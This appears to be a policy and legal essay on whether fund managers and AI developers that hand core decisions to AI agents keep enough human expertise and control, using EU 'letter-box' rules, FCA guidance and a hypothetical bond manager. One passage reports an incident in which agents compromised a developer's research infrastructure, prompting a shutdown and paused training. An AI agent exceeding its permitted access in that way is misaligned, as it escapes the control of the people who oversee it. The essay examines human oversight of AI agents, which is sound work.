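Another argument, a practical one, is that a firm knows its own systems better than any regulator does. If it must bear the cost of mistakes, it can look for the cheapest way to prevent them, which might be more staff, tighter limits on the agent, better monitoring or not using an agent at all. A staffing rule would impose one of these on every firm. It could also become outdated quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for banking and finance, argued against introducing rules or guidance on agentic AI prematurely, and wanted any intervention to address specific points of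 genuine uncertainty.

Mills found that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound". Firms wanted to know how to apply it to AI, but none argued for changing the model of accountability. He also argues for holding individuals responsible as well as firms, because a firm racing to adopt AI might come to treat fines as a cost of doing business, while a person who could lose a career is less likely to do so.

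The description of agents as tools also fits most of their current uses. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 financial firms, of which 105 answered detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80 per cent of those 105 had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year. When an agent does research for a person who makes the decision, there is little reason to treat it differently from other software. It is harder to argue that agents are just tools in the few firms where they take core decisions.

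### What the FCA expects

The FCA does not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI. In autumn 2026 it explained twice how the existing ones apply. The first explanation, *AI in financial services* (2026), gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. The FCA published it in October to help firms apply the existing framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

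O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that one of the FCA's concerns was "overreliance" on AI providers. Liability alone would not explain this concern, because a firm that relies too heavily on a provider is just as liable as one that does not. The FCA evidently cares about what the firm can still do for itself.

The second explanation, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November. The fullest account of it is Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

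Much of the statement concerns consumer products, such as agents that move a customer's money or arrange a loan. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports, for example, that firms should establish how customers authorise an agent's transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have given it. The FCA did not write the statement with the letter-box problem in mind, but the principle of accountability covers any regulated firm. Expecting a firm to understand an agent's risks also amounts to a modest requirement of substance, because a firm cannot show that it understands them if nobody who works there does. Albu's account does not mention how many such people a firm needs, or whether they must be able to take over the agent's work.

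### The senior managers regime

In UK financial regulation, a senior manager is a named person who answers to the regulator for a defined part of a firm. The firm describes that part in a statement of responsibilities, and the regulator must approve the appointment. These rules first applied to banks in 2016 and have covered most other financial firms, including fund managers, since December 2019.

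Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can penalise a senior manager for a firm's breach only if it shows that the breach occurred, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. A manager who passes this last "reasonable steps" test avoids a penalty for the breach, however much money the AI agent lost.

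The FCA's conduct rules also require a senior manager who delegates a responsibility inside the firm to take reasonable steps to give it to an appropriate person and to oversee that person effectively. The rule was plainly written for people, but a manager could apply the same standard to an agent by testing it before relying on it, watching its results and acting on warnings.

The requirement to take reasonable steps can be demanding, as a case from before the rise of AI agents shows. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which a company in its parent's group had built and would run. After the move, many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found he had not taken reasonable steps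 to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, and in particular that he had too easily accepted the supplier's assurance that it was ready. A senior manager who accepted a vendor's word that its trading agent was safe would be in a similar position.

This is good evidence for the view that legal responsibility is enough, because the regulator punished a failure to supervise technology without needing a letter-box test, though only five years after the failure.

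Mills agrees with most of the firms he consulted that the regime works well when people use AI as an assistant or adviser. He expects oversight to get harder when the person only approves what the AI has prepared. When the person only observes, he thinks "meaningful human control" will be hard to demonstrate, and accountability will be clear but "harder to exercise", meaning that the senior manager responsible for the agent may have little control over what it does. Mills thinks more transparent models and better tools for checking them could reduce the problem.

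Firms must also decide which senior manager is responsible. The FCA and the PRA see no need for a new senior role dedicated to AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects that in many firms the focus will therefore fall on the chief operations function, which normally runs technology. The consultancy PA Consulting argues that firms should not use AI as a reason to transfer accountability to technology teams.

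At a fund manager, the operations chief can tell whether the trading agent is running, secure and within its limits, but may have no idea whether its portfolio makes sense. If an agent chooses the investments, the person who answers for it needs to understand investments. A firm that puts operations in charge treats the agent as equipment and may leave nobody to question its investment decisions.

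### How clear the "reasonable steps" are

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial regulators and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects under the senior managers regime. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) says the committee's report quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. Aveni complained that managers were accountable for something the regulator had not finished explaining. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that legal experts had also called on the FCA to fill gaps in its rules.

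David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the October examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The FCA published its statement on agentic AI six days after that article. According to Albu, the statement lists what firms should understand about their systems but not which steps would be reasonable for a senior manager to take.

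The standard is partly vague on purpose, because what is reasonable for a small lender with one chatbot differs from what is reasonable for a fund manager whose agents trade all day. If there were a list of approved steps, firms would also be tempted just to tick them off. The Irish fund managers who filled every required post but did little to question their delegates show this risk. But a flexible standard usually becomes clearer through cases, and there do not yet appear to be any about AI agents.

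What counts as reasonable steps is uncertain, and the answer determines whether holding managers responsible will protect the firm's substance. It will if those steps include keeping people who can supervise the agent and overrule it, but not if a policy document and an assurance from the vendor are enough.

### Is an AI agent a tool or a delegate?

The argument from responsibility assumes that an AI agent is a tool, as American law has traditionally held. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law on acting for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under the *Restatement*, a program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control.

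In UK fund law, the lack of legal personality does not by itself prevent an AI agent from managing a fund. Under the FCA's guidance on managing funds, something without legal personality, such as a general partnership in England, can still carry on the activity. But the ban on unlicensed financial business applies to a "person", which the Interpretation Act 1978 extends to a body of persons, whether incorporated or not. This covers a partnership but not an AI agent. The agent is therefore neither the manager nor a delegate, and its legal position depends on which company, if any, is responsible for it.

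Suppose a fund manager downloads a model that anyone may run, builds an agent on its own computers and lets the agent choose the fund's bonds. No other company takes part in the decisions. In fund law, delegation means giving work to a third party. Its conditions, such as a good reputation and a written contract, make sense only for another business. The agent is therefore a tool, even if nobody at the firm can explain its choices.

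The letter-box ban probably does not apply to a firm that runs its own AI agent. Under the directive, the Commission had to define when a manager has delegated too much, so it would be a stretch to apply that definition to a manager that has delegated nothing to a third party. That holds although one of the situations in Article 82, the loss of power to take decisions in key areas, is worded without reference to delegation. Oddly, a company with two employees and a portfolio manager in Singapore may therefore be a letter-box entity, while the same company with a trading agent on its own server probably is not.

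The letter-box rule is the most specific test of substance, but it would not apply to the second company because an AI agent is legally a tool. The regulator could still hold the company to fund managers' general duty to use adequate human and technical resources, though that duty lacks the rule's specific requirements.

More often, a firm builds its agent on a model that another company runs. DIGIT reports that third-party systems made up 39 per cent of the AI systems in the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share was 53 per cent, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. The firm chooses the task, supplies the data and sets the limits, while the provider runs and updates the model.

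A recital to the Commission's regulation excludes off-the-shelf software from the delegation rules, but it covers technical and administrative functions that assist with management. A general-purpose model seems to count as off-the-shelf software, and it assists with management when it summarises company reports. When it selects the bonds, however, it performs the main task, which the recital does not cover, even if other customers use the same model to write emails.

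If selecting the bonds made the provider a delegate, it would need authorisation as an asset manager or special approval from the regulator. So would every provider whose model a client had connected to a portfolio, perhaps without the provider's knowledge. Regulators are unlikely to adopt an interpretation with that result. The better view is that, at least in law, the provider supplies a tool and the firm uses it to make the investment decisions.

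The firm must still keep some control. According to the law firm Herrington Carmichael's *FCA Approach to AI*, firms using third-party AI must comply with the FCA's rules on outsourcing and operational resilience. Where the outsourcing rules apply in full, a firm must keep the expertise to supervise what it has outsourced, which is very close to the first situation in Article 82. Whether a firm has usable rights against a model provider is a separate problem.

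Suppose a company offers to run the whole portfolio using an AI agent that makes the investment decisions. The company designs the agent, chooses its data and strategy, and operates it, while the fund manager specifies the fund's policy and receives a monthly report. This is the same service that a firm in Singapore would provide, except that it has no human portfolio managers. The vendor is a company with its own staff and discretion, so it can be a delegate, and its work is portfolio management. It should therefore need authorisation or special approval, and the letter-box test should apply to the fund manager in full.

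The FCA's statement supports this conclusion. Albu reports that the FCA told firms that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, which depends on what the business does. The statement was about consumer products, but the principle is just as sensible for a vendor that serves fund managers.

Vendors will have a reason to structure their contracts differently, for example by licensing an agent as software and leaving an employee of the fund manager to press the button that sends the trades. ESMA's position on investment advisers is that a manager who follows advice without a qualified analysis of its own is still delegating. That position would be a good answer to this arrangement if regulators are willing to extend it to software.

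### What agency law adds

A court in California has considered a similar defence in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, and claims that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that the employers make the decisions.

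In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and moving others forward. The judge distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. It made no difference to her that Workday used AI instead of people. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants too.

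These were early rulings. In 2024 the judge assumed that Mobley's allegations were true and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The case also depends on American employment statutes, so it does not bind anyone interpreting European fund law, but its reasoning carries over. The possible agent was Workday the company, not its program. A court can therefore accept that software is not a legal person and still treat the vendor as someone to whom the customer has delegated a decision. The same reasoning would cover a vendor that runs a portfolio, but not a fund manager that runs its own software.

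In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law to identify the problems that arise when anyone hands discretion to another, rather than to decide who is legally an agent. Kolt finds the same problems with AI. The agent may have information that the principal (the person it acts for) lacks. Its instructions never cover every situation, so it must use judgement, and it may not use that judgement in the principal's interest. It may also pass tasks on to other agents.

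Principals have traditionally dealt with these problems by paying for good results, monitoring the work, and dismissing or suing an agent who misbehaves. Kolt argues that these methods work less well on AI agents, which do not respond to bonuses or lawsuits as people do and may act too quickly and opaquely for a person to follow. If Kolt is right, even a fund manager with in-house software faces most of the difficulties of delegation with fewer of the usual remedies. The legal classification determines who pays for a mistake but does little to help the firm prevent one.

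Calling an agent a tool may even weaken liability. In general, an employer must compensate people whom an employee wrongs in the course of work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Someone who causes harm with a tool often has to pay only if they were careless. Suppose a fund manager bought a well-regarded agent, tested it and kept it within its limits, and the agent then made a trade that no competent human would have made. Investors who had to prove carelessness might struggle to show what the manager did wrong. Fund law avoids this problem for delegates by leaving the manager's liability unchanged, but that rule does not cover software that does not count as a delegate.

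### Someone to blame

A more basic objection is that responsibility is of little use if the responsible person cannot prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

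One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Elish argues that accounts focused on pilot error pay too little attention to the design of the system around the pilots.

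A senior manager could end up in the same position, named in the statement of responsibilities but with no staff who understand the agent and no practical way to run the fund without it. If the agent fails, the regulator can punish the manager, but the investors have still lost their money. This almost exactly matches Mills's expectation that accountability will remain clear but become harder to exercise.

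The comparison is limited because Elish writes mainly about operators such as pilots, who did not choose the system they worked with. A senior manager usually has a say in whether the firm adopts an agent, how much authority it gets and how many people supervise it. It is fair to blame a manager who dismissed the analysts and then could not tell what the agent was doing. The reasonable steps test also protects a manager who had no realistic way to prevent the breach. The manager most at risk of unfair blame is one who inherits an agent after the people who understood it have left.

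A stronger reply from defenders of responsibility is that liability gives firms a reason to keep the capacity to supervise their agents. Suppose a supervising team costs £1 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a £100 million error from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The team reduces the expected loss by £2 million a year. A firm that would have to pay for the whole error will keep the team, even if no rule requires it to.

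The calculation changes if the firm cannot pay. With only £20 million to lose, the same firm would save an expected £400,000 a year by keeping the team, which is less than the team costs, so it would do better financially to dismiss the team and risk insolvency. This is a realistic problem because fund managers often look after far more money than they own. Personal penalties for senior managers help, because a ban harms the manager however little capital the firm has. But they help only if managers expect the regulator to treat the loss of the team as a failure to take reasonable steps.

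Legal responsibility has also failed to ensure control when firms delegated to people. Link, for example, was legally responsible for the Woodford fund but did not control the fund's liquidity in time.

Early evidence on AI suggests the same, though less clearly. UK firms are already responsible for their AI systems, and 94 per cent of those that completed the Bank of England and FCA survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. Yet only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, according to DIGIT. Some of the others may use AI only for minor tasks that need little monitoring. But the gap is what one would expect if liability makes firms more willing to write policies than to pay for supervision.

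Liability also comes late, because the regulator can penalise a senior manager only after the firm has broken a rule. An agent may perform well for years while the firm loses the people who could replace it. The letter-box rule allows a supervisor to act during those years, before any investor has lost money. The FCA could do something similar within the senior managers regime by treating maintaining the capacity to supervise agents as one of the reasonable steps, and checking it before anything goes wrong. Mills moves in that direction by recommending that firms show how their controls operate, keep testing AI systems after deployment, and detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds.

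## The view that a firm must keep the people and the power to decide

Investors may know whom to sue without knowing whether anyone at the firm can manage their fund. A stricter view makes the ability to manage it a separate requirement. On this view, a firm whose people cannot judge, change or reverse its core decisions is a letter-box entity, whoever is liable for the results. This applies even if its agents have made money every year and its senior managers are ready to pay for any mistake.

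This view is a proposal about what regulators and boards should require, since the legal ban probably does not cover a firm that runs its own agents. The idea behind it is a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in managers' decisions, applies this distinction to AI systems. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. A board could lose control in the same way while keeping all its formal rights.

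Firms are already moving in this direction. Calvello (2025) argued in *Investment Management in a Box* that AI could fill every essential function of an asset manager. Hedgeweek has since reported on a new fund from Lumenai, which had no performance history at the time. Javier Sánchez of ETS Asset Management Factory described the fund as having AI agents "acting as decision-makers within defined constraints".

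### The four situations as questions about AI agents

Each situation in Article 82 translates into a question that an inspector could put to a firm with AI agents.

| Situation in Article 82 | Question about AI agents | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The firm has lost the expertise and resources to supervise | Can staff tell an agent's bad decisions from its good ones without relying on the agent? | Tests with planted errors; the staff's own analyses; the hours they have for review |
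| (b) The firm has lost the power to take key decisions | Do people settle the main questions of policy, and could they settle them differently? | Proposals they rejected or changed; options they raised themselves |
| (c) The firm has lost its rights over the delegate or cannot use them | Can the firm find out why an agent acted, and give it instructions that it follows? | Records of trades that the inspector picks at random; trial instructions; the contract with the model provider |
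| (d) The firm has delegated much more investment management than it performs | Do agents do much more of the investment management than people? | A breakdown of the fund's risk and return by who made the decisions behind them |

Finding planted errors would be better evidence of expertise than a CV. Suppose an examiner hides 20 flawed trades in a list of 200. Staff who find 18 of them, and wrongly flag only a few sound trades, can supervise the agent. Staff who flag half the list at random will find about ten but also wrongly flag about 90 sound trades, so the number of false alarms matters as much as the number of errors found.

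Situation (a) also covers managing the risks of the delegation itself. With an AI agent, one risk is that an update from the model provider changes the agent's behavior, and someone at the firm has to be able to notice the change.

EU fund managers must soon file reports on their delegates, and these could serve as a model for reports on AI agents. Walkers' *AIFMD II 101* (2024) explains that the manager must list the problems it finds and give a date for fixing each one. Such a list would help answer the questions under (a) and (b), because an inspector could check whether anything had changed by that date.

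### A manager with six staff and €2 billion

Tarnbrook, a hypothetical fund manager, runs a single bond fund of €2 billion. It has six staff: a chief executive, two portfolio managers, a risk manager, a compliance officer and a software engineer. It delegates nothing to other fund managers. Its AI agents, which run on a model rented from a provider, choose which bonds to buy and sell, and send the orders.

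The chief executive, the portfolio managers and the risk manager form an investment committee. They decide how sensitive the fund should be to interest rates, how much it lends to weaker companies, which countries it invests in and how much currency risk it takes. They do their own analysis before each decision.

Of the 10,000 investment decisions Tarnbrook makes in a year, the agents make 9,800 and the committee makes 200. Each week the portfolio managers pick 20 of the agents' trades and work out for themselves whether each one made sense. Twice this year they found that the agents were buying too many bonds that would be hard to sell, and the engineer tightened the limits the same day. Tarnbrook also keeps a log of what each agent read, calculated and ordered.

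Tarnbrook seems to do well under (a), (b) and (c), since its staff can recognise poor trades, set the fund's policy and give instructions that change what the agents do. Situation (d) is harder to judge.

### Counting decisions and weighing them

The agents make 98 per cent of the decisions by number, which exceeds the committee's 2 per cent "by a substantial margin" on any reading. Their share is even higher when measured by assets, because they trade the whole €2 billion.

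Weighing the decisions by risk gives a different answer. The usual measure of a fund's risk is the standard deviation of its returns, which is larger the more the returns fluctuate. Suppose that if Tarnbrook followed the committee's 200 decisions and held only average bonds of each kind, its yearly returns would have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The agents' choice of particular bonds adds fluctuations of its own, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If these two sources of risk are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

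4² + 2² = 16 + 4 = 20

The committee's decisions account for 80 per cent of the fund's risk and the agents' decisions for 20 per cent. By this measure, the people do four times as much of the investment management as the agents.

The text of Article 82 supports weighing decisions by importance rather than counting them. Its criteria include the importance of the delegated assets for the fund's risk and return, but not the number of decisions. A count is also easy to distort, because an agent can add 49 decisions to its total by splitting one purchase into 50 orders.

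Risk is also an imperfect measure. The two sources of risk may not be independent, for example if the agents tend to buy bonds that fall most when the whole market falls. With a correlation of 0.5, the total variance rises from 20 to 28, and the extra 8 comes from the committee's and the agents' decisions together. The committee's share is then anywhere from 57 to 86 per cent, depending on how much of the extra 8 is attributed to the committee.

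Another criterion, how important the delegated assets are to the fund's investment goals, could also count against Tarnbrook. Suppose Tarnbrook promises to beat a bond index. The committee's decisions might produce roughly the return of a cheap index fund, while the agents' choices produce all of the extra return that investors are paying for. A supervisor would then have to decide whether the committee's control over most of the risk makes up for its small contribution to the goal. If Tarnbrook promises only a steady income at moderate risk, the committee's decisions matter most on both criteria, and Tarnbrook should pass.

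### Three ways Tarnbrook could fail

Suppose first that the agents also draft the 200 policy decisions, each with a recommendation, and the committee approves every one. The committee's meeting records would look much as they did before. But if it meets for two hours a month, it has 24 hours a year for 200 decisions, or about seven minutes for each.

A committee that approves everything may still be in control, because its members may have done their own analysis and agreed, or the agents may have learned what they want. But as the technology adviser Neely (2026) writes of a wealth manager whose agents prepare plans for its advisers, "Final approval is not the same thing as an independent decision" (*The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)*). Tarnbrook fails once the committee's members no longer have the time or the independent information to reach a different answer.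 It has then lost the power to take key decisions, which is situation (b). It also fails under (d), because the agents now in effect set all of the fund's risk instead of 20 per cent.

In another variation, the committee does its own analysis again, but one portfolio manager retires and the last one resigns a few months later. The agents go on trading and the returns look normal. Tarnbrook still has four full-time staff, and its chief executive and risk manager could count as the two full-time people AIFMD II requires to run a fund management firm. But the chief executive came from sales, and the risk manager, who can calculate how much the fund might lose, has never had to judge whether a company will repay its debts. Nobody at Tarnbrook can now tell whether the agents are choosing good bonds, so the firm fails under (a).

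Article 82 contains no grace period, so read literally, the firm stops complying on the day the last portfolio manager leaves. A sensible supervisor would probably allow a short gap if Tarnbrook stopped the agents from taking new positions while it hired a replacement. The result would also differ if the risk manager had spent ten years analysing company debt, because the requirement is that someone has the knowledge, whatever their title.

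Finally, suppose that both portfolio managers stay but the model provider refuses to let Tarnbrook inspect its records of how it trained and updated the model. Tarnbrook can probably accept this if it has its own logs and can test each new version on past trades before using it. It cannot see how the model reasons, but if it delegated to a human portfolio manager in Singapore, its right to inspect would likewise cover only the delegate's books and premises.

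The refusal is much more serious if the agents run on the provider's computers, the provider holds the only logs, and it can change the agents without notice. Tarnbrook then receives a list of trades and cannot find out how they were decided. Tarnbrook fails under (c) even if the provider still accepts its instructions, because (c) covers the rights to inquire and inspect as well as the right to instruct.

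### An AI developer whose models write its code

Companies that develop AI have handed much of their own work to agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, so agents supplied about three-quarters of the total.

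By this count, both companies would fail a test like (d). But a developer's core decisions are which research to pursue, which models to train and whether to release them, and writing code is mostly a way to carry them out. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is also a count, and a decision to train a much larger model can fit into one sentence.

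The models are also starting to help choose experiments. In one Anthropic project, published in April 2026, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and the scoring method, much as people at Tarnbrook set the policy and agents choose the bonds.

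Anthropic also tested how well its models judge what to do next, asking them for the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred those of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held generally, the model would do better overall than a researcher only if the researcher went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. People therefore still had good reason to make these choices themselves, although the best model's rate at the moments where researchers had gone wrong had risen from 51 to 64 per cent in five months.

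Expertise, the subject of (a), is under more pressure. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, but if Claude both writes and checks the code, someone still has to know when to distrust the code and the review. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", though a single remark does not show how common the feeling is.

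OpenAI's researchers still seem to follow the work fairly closely. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company published newer figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

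A person can supervise this kind of work without reading every line. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a software project whose operator left the coding and much of the technical review to agents. She alone decided what went into the live system, and she kept the agents from accessing its data. She did not need to reconstruct every coding decision, but she had to know what each review covered and what conclusions its results could support. A developer would be in situation (a) if nobody on its staff had this knowledge of its reviews.

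An incident at OpenAI is also evidence about the power to decide, because people there could still stop work after agents had got further than they should have. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

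A developer runs its own models, so no provider can refuse it an inspection, but outsiders have a harder time checking what happens inside the company. The research group METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

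The inspection was still useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If staff underestimate how much of the research their models can do, they may also underestimate how much supervision the models need.

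On this evidence, which comes mostly from the companies themselves, neither developer is a letter-box. People choose the direction of the research, and those at OpenAI have recently used their power to stop it. A developer would become a letter-box if its staff approved research plans they could not evaluate, or could check a change to the training code only by asking the model that wrote it.

### What failing could mean without a licence

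A fund manager that becomes a letter-box entity can lose its licence. AI developers and online shops have no comparable status, so the test would need some other consequence for those that fail it.

One candidate remedy is lifting the corporate veil. A company is legally separate from its owners, who normally do not have to pay its debts, but courts occasionally set this protection aside. Kanojia (2026), in *Fiduciary Black Boxes*, examines the doctrine for companies whose AI agents make the decisions, and points out that company law has never had to deal with a non-human delegate. The remedy would fit badly, at least in England, where courts lift the veil mainly when someone uses a company to evade an obligation. A firm that has let its experts leave has not necessarily evaded an obligation, and its shareholders may have had no say in letting them go.

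Directors are a better target because UK company law requires them to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director who approves whatever an agent recommends may breach both duties, and the company can sue. However, *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests that these duties could lose importance. Owners give managers discretion because no one can plan for every event. When a decision can be computed, that discretion matters less, and so do the duties of loyalty and care that govern it. This is plausible for buying raw materials at the best price, but less convincing for choosing what to compute and how much risk to accept, which remain matters of judgement.

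Customers and investors could also write into their contracts what happens if key people leave. Private equity funds often have "key person" clauses, which typically suspend new investments if certain named people leave. A pension fund could ask Tarnbrook for a similar clause covering the last person able to judge the agents' trades.

A law for AI developers could start with disclosure. OpenAI wants a rule requiring it and other developers to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. These reports could include who makes the core decisions and how often people change what the agents propose. A stronger law could require a firm that fails the test to narrow its agents' mandate until it has people who can supervise them. That would fit the problem better than a fine because it would limit the agents to what the staff can handle.

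### How far the analogy with fund delegates holds

The letter-box rule was meant for delegates that are separate companies with their own interests. Such a company earns fees, has other clients and may want to hide its mistakes, while an AI agent earns nothing and has no business to protect. The agent may still pursue something the firm did not intend, but that is a fault in its design or instructions, and the firm can test for it. For example, it can have the agent repeat last year's decisions a thousand times under slightly different conditions, which few human portfolio managers would agree to do.

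The FCA thinks the rule's other purpose was to stop firms from escaping regulation by turning the licensed manager into a shell. A company that runs agents on its own computers has moved nothing out of the regulator's reach. The FCA also says that its guidance on delegation does not apply between branches of the same firm, so handing work to the firm's own software hardly seems to count as delegation either.

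Supporters of the stricter view can point to the FCA's broader approach for cases outside Article 82, under which it considers how important the manager's tasks are and how far the manager can and does exercise control. None of these factors depends on whether the delegate has interests of its own or is in another country. Without its portfolio managers, Tarnbrook would do badly on all of them.

This answer shows that measuring control is sensible, but not that the rule covers agents. The FCA wrote the guidance to decide when another business is really managing the fund, and if Tarnbrook's software chooses the bonds, no other business is doing so.

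The stricter view is more persuasive for AI agents than for human delegates because delegating to agents may leave nobody who understands the portfolio, as could happen if Tarnbrook lost its last portfolio manager. When a manager in Dublin becomes a letter-box, the portfolio managers in Singapore still understand the fund, and their own regulator normally supervises them. The rule's original reasons apply less to AI agents, but the danger to investors from a manager without substance may be greater.

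The FCA comes close to this view in its answer on managers that are not legal persons. It explains that the law is meant to stop such a manager from running a fund, not to exempt it from needing a licence. The FCA had bodies such as partnerships in mind, but investors presumably need at least as much protection from a program that nobody supervises.

### Would the test penalise firms whose agents decide better?

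If an AI agent makes better decisions than people do, a rule that keeps people in charge could leave investors worse off. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence for the premise. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train models to be less prone to faults such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

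The agents had public benchmarks to aim at, so someone had already decided what counted as success. They have done less well when they had to find a promising idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains, even after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

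These results support letting agents choose the bonds while people set the policy, but they may not hold for long. Hall and Myers mention broader analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has been doubling every three months and already exceeds a baseline set by human experts.

Even if agents also become better at Tarnbrook's 200 policy decisions, situations (a), (b) and (c) would cost investors little. They require people who can judge and overrule the agents, and those people can leave a good decision alone. If Tarnbrook's six staff cost €1.5 million a year, that is 0.075 per cent of the fund.

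The objection does succeed against (d). A firm that let better agents set most of the risk would fail on the comparison alone, however well its people supervised them. The comparison makes some sense between two companies, because a manager that performs almost none of the work has a weak claim to be the manager, but when the work goes to software, no one else has a claim to that role. Supporters of the stricter view would do best to drop (d) for AI agents and keep the other three.

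Someone also has to establish that the agents are better, and a fund's returns are a slow way to find out. Suppose Tarnbrook's agents add half a percentage point a year on average, with the same standard deviation of 2 points as before. After *n* years, the uncertainty in their average result (its standard error) is 2/√*n* points. By a common statistical standard, the average should be at least twice its standard error before anyone rules out luck, which would take 64 years. People who can examine the reasons for individual trades may find out much sooner, and (a) requires a firm to keep those people.

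It is less clear how expert these people must be, because overseers have often controlled delegates who knew more than they did. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law, under which Congress gives power to expert agencies and courts review the agencies' decisions. Congress must state a principle to guide the agency, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. Judges who cannot tell whether a technical decision is correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification made up afterwards. Caputo proposes similar requirements for AI systems that help govern AI, and thinks that tools for examining a model's reasoning might eventually reveal more than people can learn about a human agency.

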